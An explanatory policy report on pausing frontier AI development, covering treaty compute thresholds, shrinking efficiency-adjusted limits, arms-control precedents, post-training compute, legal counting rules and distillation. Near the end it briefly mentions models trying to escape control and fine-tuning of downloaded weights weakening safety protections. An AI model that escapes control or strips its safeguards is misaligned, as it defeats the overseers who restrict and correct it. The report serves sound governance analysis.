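MIRI chose its registration rule to match its limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which gives each chip about two and a half times the useful speed in the table. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level at which monitoring starts, but would take impractically long to reach the banned level.

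Few hobbyists would have to register anything under MIRI's 16-chip limit, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But MIRI concedes that the limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

Chips spread across many small sites also count as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips work on the same job. Training methods that rarely exchange updates could keep a network under that limit, so inspectors might have to rely on the same-job test.

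The lower the limit, the smaller such a network can be. If slow connections didn't hamper training, 20 groups of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 20,000 groups. Real networks would need more groups, because exchanging updates takes time and makes training less efficient.

MIRI's earlier argument that a technician would probably report a secret network was about a network with tens of thousands of sites. A few trusted people could run a network of 20 sites. That smaller network could train a model that MIRI's treaty forbids, but not one that rivals the largest models.

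Koopmanschap and Barten expect distributed training and better hardware to make any compute threshold harder to maintain. The same computation will fit into smaller buildings, and some of it may move to gaming chips, which most treaty plans don't track.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better algorithms and better data. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, a treaty has to lower its limit at the same rate to keep covering the same capability. For a limit that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP:

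limit after three years = 10²⁵ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁵ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

If negotiators left the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, in the third year a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start.

The clusters inspectors have to monitor shrink too. After three years, a rule that began at 16 H100s would have to cover a single H100. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. They doubt anyone could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try.

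The main advantage of the 10²⁷ limit is that a secret project would at first need a large site to reach it in a year, with about 79,000 H100s. That advantage would fade quickly. If the limit had to fall threefold a year to keep up with progress, it would be eight times lower in less than two years. A secret project could then reach it in a year with about 10,000 H100s, at a site near the edge of what satellites can find.

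Efficiency gains would also weaken the limit before a treaty takes effect. If efficiency has tripled every year since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a developer could match that model in December 2026 with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's limit. MIRI expected gains like these, and chose a low limit partly because it assumed that governments would need one to two years to agree.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

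The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. MIRI relies on their work, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues, but MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. Aguirre cites a slower rate from image recognition, where the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

If efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 6.4 × 10²³ after three years to restrict the same capabilities. If it improved tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall to 10²², the level at which monitoring of training would begin under MIRI's proposal. Aguirre concedes that if even the 2.5-fold rate held for the most capable systems, a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long.

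Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which an average hides. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer (the design behind nearly all of today's language models), cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues worry more about another jump of this kind than about steady improvement, because inspectors would have little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation from the start that a compute limit would hardly restrict it.

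People also disagree about how much of this progress would help a small secret project. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one critic objected to plans that treat restrictions on giant data centres as enough to prevent extinction. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Some methods save a lot of computation in a very large run but little in a small one. If most progress is like that, a project with a few hundred chips would gain much less than threefold a year, and a limit on large runs would hold for longer.

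The 90% figure is hard to apply to a treaty. The remaining tenth could include the methods most useful to a secret project, and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP still permits runs large enough to benefit from many of the other methods. Researchers could measure these benefits by comparing old and new methods in runs of several sizes, and negotiators would need the results before choosing a limit.

MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research is meant to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Under its draft, developers who train above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar algorithm would have evidence of forbidden research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would slow the fall.

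### Who would lower the limit

Each draft therefore needs a way to revise its numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel, and regulators with the power to act quickly. They cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The panel would give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less computation than before. Al Ramiah and colleagues also recommend a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

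This method always lags behind the research, since someone has to train the more efficient model before the panel can test it. A pause also leaves fewer new models to test. MIRI's draft treaty partly avoids this problem by allowing monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, from which inspectors could learn how much developers can do with a given amount of compute.

The draft lets the director of its technical body change a limit immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit by doing nothing. If they disagreed for a year, the old limit would stay in force while the capability it allowed grew about threefold.

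Each government would also have reasons to resist lowering the limit. American companies would no longer be allowed to train models that had been legal the year before, and Chinese companies might suspect that the limit had moved because they were catching up. A schedule of automatic reductions would avoid repeated negotiations, but governments would have to agree on the rate in advance, and the available estimates differ widely.

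### Lessons from arms control

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for most parts of their treaty. They say the precedents show that similar measures are politically and practically feasible, not that such measures would work for AI.

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit made it harder to develop larger warheads, and stating it as a number left less to argue about than a general description would have. But the size of an explosion is much closer to what the negotiators wanted to limit than FLOP are to a model's abilities, so the limit did not have to be lowered each year to keep the same meaning.

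States have also accepted arms limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 led the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads. MIRI's limit would also be lower than the compute used to train many existing models. But governments can't scrap a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft leaves existing models in use and restricts their further training.

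In 1963, negotiators banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty that followed this example would forbid only the training runs inspectors could reliably detect, which would favour a limit closer to 10²⁷ FLOP than to 10²⁴. MIRI considered ease of monitoring but gave it little weight, because a limit that is easy to check could still be high enough to permit a catastrophe.

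The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues argue that this record, which most people would call a success, would be a failure for AI, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft treaty therefore has signatories act against AI projects in countries that haven't joined, first through diplomacy and sanctions, then by disrupting the projects by other means if those fail.

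The NPT also offers a precedent for including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear sites under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

Arms treaties can also end when a party decides to leave. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A state that left an AI treaty would still have its chips, whereas a navy that leaves a treaty needs years to build new battleships. If Colossus 2 resumed training at the useful speed assumed above, its 1.1 million H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days.

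Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. If governments destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Their draft treaty instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models. They consider this a necessary compromise between safety and political support.

### A long halt or a temporary one

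One argument for a treaty is that if only one or two countries paused, others would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should justify a global halt, and that people who worry mainly about unemployment or war might support one too.

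The proposal acknowledges that a halt would delay useful technology, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. As of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so the proposal recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

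The technical obstacles may be easier to overcome. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, a serious effort could enable inspectors to verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware. Aguirre argues that a compute limit would need only a handful of large companies to cooperate, though the export-control record suggests that this applies more to new chips than to those already sold.

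Plan A's supporters accept the need for a deal but reject a complete and permanent pause. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they expect such a pause to collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. A longer pause would also give secret projects more time to succeed. Plan A's supporters would therefore use a temporary pause to negotiate, then let companies advance slowly under shared rules.

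Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also end before researchers had solved the problem. It would be easier for governments to lift a long halt early than to extend a short one after companies had spent years preparing to restart.

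MIRI's plan would forbid much AI research, partly to keep its compute limit effective. AI Futures Project's plan would instead make all research public, so that every country could see what the others were doing and companies outside the leading few could catch up. That plan would also rely on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's hardware if the other side broke the agreement.

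Public research would help governments measure how quickly they needed to tighten their limits, but it would also help anyone training in secret. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a case in which researchers find a way for models to keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because the work is public, companies all over the world quickly notice, and any covert project would get the method too. The method could be worth a lot of money, but regulators have been approving models based on pre-release tests, and a model that keeps learning could gain abilities those tests never covered.

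## Can fine-tuning and other post-training be paused?

A limit on new training runs lets companies keep training the models they already have. Post-training jobs range from an hour on one chip to a month on ten thousand chips, so a rule that works for the largest jobs may miss the smallest.

### How each method changes a model

Fine-tuning works much like pre-training, but on examples that someone has chosen, such as questions paired with good answers.

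*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training small models to plan trips using software tools. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 1,198 worked examples, which a larger model had generated, and went through the set four times. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 7 billion × (1,198 × 4 × 10,000) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

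One H100 could finish this in about an hour and a half, at a cost of about $3.

Low-rank adapters further reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. For example, if a layer's weights form a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, the developer can train one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized table of changes to add to the original. The two small tables hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the layer.

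Training an adapter instead of fine-tuning the whole model mainly saves memory, because chips must store extra values for every weight they train. It cuts computation by only about a third, since each token still has to pass through the whole model. Under a compute threshold, training an adapter therefore counts almost the same as a full fine-tune, even though the finished adapter is a small file that is easy to store and copy.

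Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers instead of examples to copy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times, then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the other twelve score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

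The trip-planning researchers also used reinforcement learning. Their model went through a set of about 1,000 tasks five times, making eight attempts at each task on every pass, or about 40,000 attempts in all. They ran the 7-billion-weight model on 16 Nvidia A100 chips, which together have about the computing power of five H100s.

### What post-training costs beside pre-training

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures on the computing used to train its models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training its V3 model took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and post-training took only 5,000. The following month the company released R1, which it had trained from the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that post-training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% as much as pre-training. An experimental version called R1-Zero, which used reinforcement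 learning alone, accounted for 101,000 of those hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $294,000. This covers only the later stages of training and leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that pre-training the base model cost about $5.3 million. News reports such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the $294,000 alone with the much higher figures for American models.

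Reinforcement learning uses fewer FLOP than its chip-hours suggest, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. Applying the lower range to all of R1's post-training gives:

147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × (5% to 20%) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP

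The table uses the same assumptions for Beam, the model whose developers spent about twice as much chip-time on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. The figure for the trip-planning model assumes that every attempt reached the maximum length the researchers allowed.

| Job | Chips and time | Chip-hours compared with pre-training | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the trip-planning model | One H100 for about 1.5 hours, or equivalent | Negligible | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
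| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 16 A100s | Negligible | At most about 10²⁰ |
| All post-training for R1 | 512 H800s for about 12 days | 5.5% | 2.6 × 10²² to 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning for Beam | About 10,500 GB300s for four weeks | About 200% | 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The leading American companies rarely publish such figures. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the labs as intensely focused on increasing this compute further.

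Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. No public data show whether this is now typical at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### How much capability it adds

Researchers noticed the policy problem before reinforcement learning became so large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models. It measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP performs as well with the technique as a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP does without it, the gain is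 5.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools gave a gain of more than 20 on some factual and mathematical tests, and used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

These gains were often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, raised scores on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it did not improve scores on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual estimates. They ran no experiments of their own and based most of the estimates on comparisons in other papers, which often gave only a lower bound.

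DeepSeek's results, published about a year later, show a similar pattern. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The next table compares the finished R1 with V3, the ordinary assistant that DeepSeek made from the same base model.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
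| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval | Instructions about format | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| C-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 68.0% | 63.7% |

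The largest gains came in mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can check answers quickly. Scores for general knowledge barely changed, and two scores fell. The comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning added, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 on reasoning from its R1 series.

Software repair improved less than contest programming because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, each attempt took so long to test that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. This was a practical limit, and companies have since had almost two years to build more tasks with automatic scoring. Kourabi and Patel attribute major gains in capability to the extra reinforcement learning compute. Many narrow improvements in commercially important areas can add up to a much more useful model.

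### Whether the gains run out

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They described the results with this curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run gets 80% of the possible gain at four times C_mid and 91% at ten times. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and the fit closely predicted the next 50,000.

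If this pattern holds for leading models, a pause would slow a company's progress most in the middle of a run and much less near the end. But the ceiling can change. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted final score from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models also reached higher ceilings. A pause on pre-training would therefore eventually limit what companies could gain from reinforcement learning.

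Other evidence is less clear about whether there is a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a curve that levels off with one that keeps rising by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed training well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and argues that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3.

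### Large reinforcement learning runs

A run like Beam's needs thousands of chips, so it would almost certainly take place in a data centre that inspectors could find. The run would be harder to recognise from outside, because most of the chips are generating text, as they do when serving customers. Checks on network traffic are also weaker for such a run than for pre-training.

The evidence is much better inside the company, because reinforcement learning leaves detailed records of its tasks and scores. AI Frontiers proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to such records at each other's leading companies. The inspectors could see whether the tasks taught coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and test the model before and after training.

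This depends on companies and governments accepting very intrusive inspections. AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose few secrets, since rival states can already steal them through employees or cyberattacks, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on research may disagree.

Stopping these runs would be fairly easy at known sites, because only a few companies have enough chips, and each has managers whom a government can hold responsible. Smaller runs would be harder to detect. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, which would draw about half a megawatt, and satellite analysts already struggle to tell 1-megawatt sites from hotels and supermarkets. A covert project could do a similar amount of training in less than two weeks if it had a good base model and tasks to train on.

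Companies could recover some of the lost progress by spending more on inference, for example by letting a model reason for longer or choosing the best of many answers. Epoch AI finds that this often improves performance more cheaply than further reinforcement learning, at least on tasks the model can already solve with enough attempts. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve tasks that it could not solve before with any amount of inference. A pause on large runs would therefore hold back some abilities that companies could not easily get another way.

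### Fine-tuning by customers

Some companies keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The customer uploads examples, pays for the training and uses the resulting model on the company's servers. The company has the training data and the new weights, and knows who ordered the job. A regulator could inspect these records without having to locate the chips used for the training.

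Such a service is also easy to stop, because the company can refuse new jobs and withdraw existing versions. A ban would mainly affect businesses that want a model to use their own terminology or handle a particular kind of document. Most would lose little, since they could put examples and instructions in the prompt instead. Davidson and colleagues found that putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved results on one set of language tests as much as training the model with more than 26 times the compute.

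The gains from any one customer's fine-tuning job are probably too narrow to matter to a pause on general capability. Regulators might still want to restrict jobs in dangerous areas such as biology, where a narrow gain could do harm. If they banned fine-tuning services altogether, some customers would download a model and train it themselves, and nobody would keep records for an inspector.

### Changes to downloaded weights

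Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can modify them. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning could weaken the safety protections in a public model. The developer has no record of who is doing this and cannot stop them.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave these models in use but limit the compute anyone can spend on modifying them. The trip-planning researchers' 16 A100s have much less computing power than the treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s, so even this very strict treaty would leave such work unmonitored.

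Sixteen H100s could do much more, reaching 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks at the speed MIRI assumes. Reinforcement learning would take longer because it uses chips less efficiently. Fully retraining the largest open-weight models requires far more memory than 16 H100s have, although adapters reduce the amount needed. A patient owner could therefore make substantial changes to a model on an unregistered cluster, though probably not as extensive as those a leading company could make with thousands of chips.

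The best downloadable models are also behind the best private ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. A pause could stop companies from publishing stronger weights for people to build on, though it would do little to stop people from improving GLM-5.3.

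### How existing rules count post-training

Laws and treaty drafts count post-training in different ways, and only the draft treaty would prohibit any of it.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Post-training of models that existed before the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU guidelines | Another company's modification of a model | One-third of the original training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties, for its changes only |
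| California's SB 53 | Original training plus later modifications | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety reports and other duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Original training plus later modifications | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety reports, other duties and possible fines |

MIRI's limit for post-training is a tenth of its limit for new training runs, because post-training builds on the compute already used to train the existing model. Beam's reinforcement learning would be at least 30 times the limit, while R1's would be below or close to it, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. The limit would therefore permit, with inspectors' approval, roughly the amount of training that doubled DeepSeek's score on AIME.

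Inspectors would also have to add up successive training jobs on the same model, or a developer could divide a large run into several permitted ones. Adding them up may be impossible for downloaded models, since nobody has a complete record of who trained what.

The EU rule instead determines who is responsible for a modified model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the AI Act only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will fall below this level. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission uses them to enforce the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

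Measured in chip-hours, R1's post-training took about one-eighteenth as much compute as V3's pre-training, so another company making R1 from V3's base model would have stayed far below the one-third threshold. If a modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took, the threshold is instead one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. R1's post-training might well have exceeded the lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

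The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat all of a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. Beam's developers could therefore double the compute used to train their model without legally creating a new one. The extra compute would still count towards the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which applies to cumulative training compute.

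California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, also counts pre-training and post-training compute together. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. A small business that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model appears to remain outside the law, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much compute itself.

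New York used the same definition in the final version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers that fail to publish required documents or report incidents face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research.

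Both states require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. Regulators can therefore hold a company to a written standard, but the company chooses that standard. The report isn't due until release, so a company can post-train a model for months before it has to publish anything about the new version.

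None of these laws gives outsiders a way to measure the compute. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. Such verification would matter much more under a pause than under a reporting law, because companies would gain more from undercounting their compute.

### Whether a ban could spare safety training

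A total ban on post-training would also stop developers from teaching models to refuse dangerous requests and from correcting faults that appear after release. Most people who want a pause would prefer to exempt this work, but that is difficult because developers use the same methods for safety as for capability, often in the same training run.

An inspector who approved R1's last round of reinforcement learning as safety training would also have approved an improvement in its programming. DeepSeek added together rewards for correct reasoning, for answers that people would prefer and for keeping to one language. It had also trained a separate model on 106,000 labelled examples to judge whether answers were safe. During the round, R1's score for answering open-ended requests on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,746 to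 2,029.

If a treaty required it, developers could train on safety examples alone, though this would probably make training less efficient and could weaken other abilities. AI Frontiers suggests a list of permitted training areas, including resistance to misuse, good behaviour, medicine and formally verified code. Inspectors would examine the data and compare the model's abilities before and after training. If a supposed safety run made the model much better at hacking, they could forbid its use.

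These comparisons would miss abilities that nobody had tested. Some safety work also makes a model more useful in general. InstructGPT's training, for example, reduced unwanted answers partly by making the model much better at doing what people asked. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much improvement to allow. If they allowed none, developers could hardly change anything, but a generous limit would let capability grow a little with every update.

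Routine fixes raise the same problem. DeepSeek added its reward for keeping to one language because R1 tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning. In a test on a smaller model, the reward made answers easier to read and slightly reduced coding performance, so an inspector could safely allow it. Khatri and colleagues' arithmetic change was also a technical fix. It corrected small mismatches between the programs that generated answers and those that learned from them, but it also raised the model's predicted final score by nine percentage points. Both changes would count as repairs under a rule based on the developer's description, but inspectors could distinguish them by testing the resulting models.

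A limit on compute would be simpler to check but would not distinguish safety work from capability work. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP leaves room for many small repairs, and even for jobs far larger than the trip-planning examples. But AI Frontiers wants developers to spend huge amounts of compute on making models resist misuse and stop trying to escape control. If that work needs runs as large as Beam's, governments would have to grant exceptions and supervise each run closely.

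Some fixes don't require changing the model. A company can block dangerous requests with a separate filter, restrict which tools the model may use or withdraw a feature. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate and found that adding an external risk control system improved safety considerably. Companies could keep updating such systems under a strict ban, but this would work only for models they host themselves, because someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filter out.

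## How much capability spreads through distillation?

A company that stops training can still help its competitors improve. They can buy access to its best model, save its answers and train their own models on them. Researchers call this distillation, and it needs very little compute.

### How a model learns from another model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) traces the method to papers from 2006 and 2015. The most informative version uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it knows. Suppose that teacher and student both read "The capital of Australia is", and that only three continuations matter:

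| Next word | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% |
| Sydney | 8% | 40% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% |

A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each word, the developer multiplies the teacher's probability by the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then adds up the results:

0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.50) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.37

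If the two models agreed completely, the result would be zero. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring the result closer to zero. From this one sentence, the student learns that Canberra is the most likely answer, and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

Developers can do this with their own models and with open-weight ones, but customers of a closed model rarely get enough information to do it. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, an undated forum post, gives the example of an OpenAI service that returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

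A customer can still distil from text alone. The customer writes or collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, then fine-tunes the student to predict the saved text token by token. In the example, the student would be trained only on the word "Canberra". Each answer carries less information than the full probabilities, so the customer needs more of them. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are much more useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

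### What students gain

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its report on R1. The company collected about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions, and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them, including some from the Qwen family. It also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the distilled models by size, and the table adds DeepSeek's result for reinforcement learning.

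| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion weights, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 14 billion weights, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion weights, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion weights, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

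Of the two models with 32 billion weights, the distilled one beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on all three tests. A distilled model with only 7 billion weights also beat the larger reinforcement learning model on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from copying a strong teacher than from doing large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, but someone has to train the teacher first.

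Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion weights, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could finish this run in about a day and a half. It would use less than a hundredth of the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for post-training an existing model, so inspectors who counted only compute would have no reason to look at it.

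A student model can learn from far fewer examples if it already knows the subject. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected reasoning for them from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. AIME has only 30 questions, so the first improvement is seven more correct answers. Training on all 59,000 examples added little. The 1,000 examples probably taught the model to use mathematics it had already learned in pre-training.

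*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports more mixed results from fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion weights on reasoning from three commercial models. The GSM8K benchmark consists of school-level word problems, and the MATH benchmark has harder competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
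| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the school problems, training on the reasoning raised the score by about 50 percentage points more than training on the answers alone. The starting score was so low that part of this gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On the harder problems, the reasoning added one to five points.

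### What students lack

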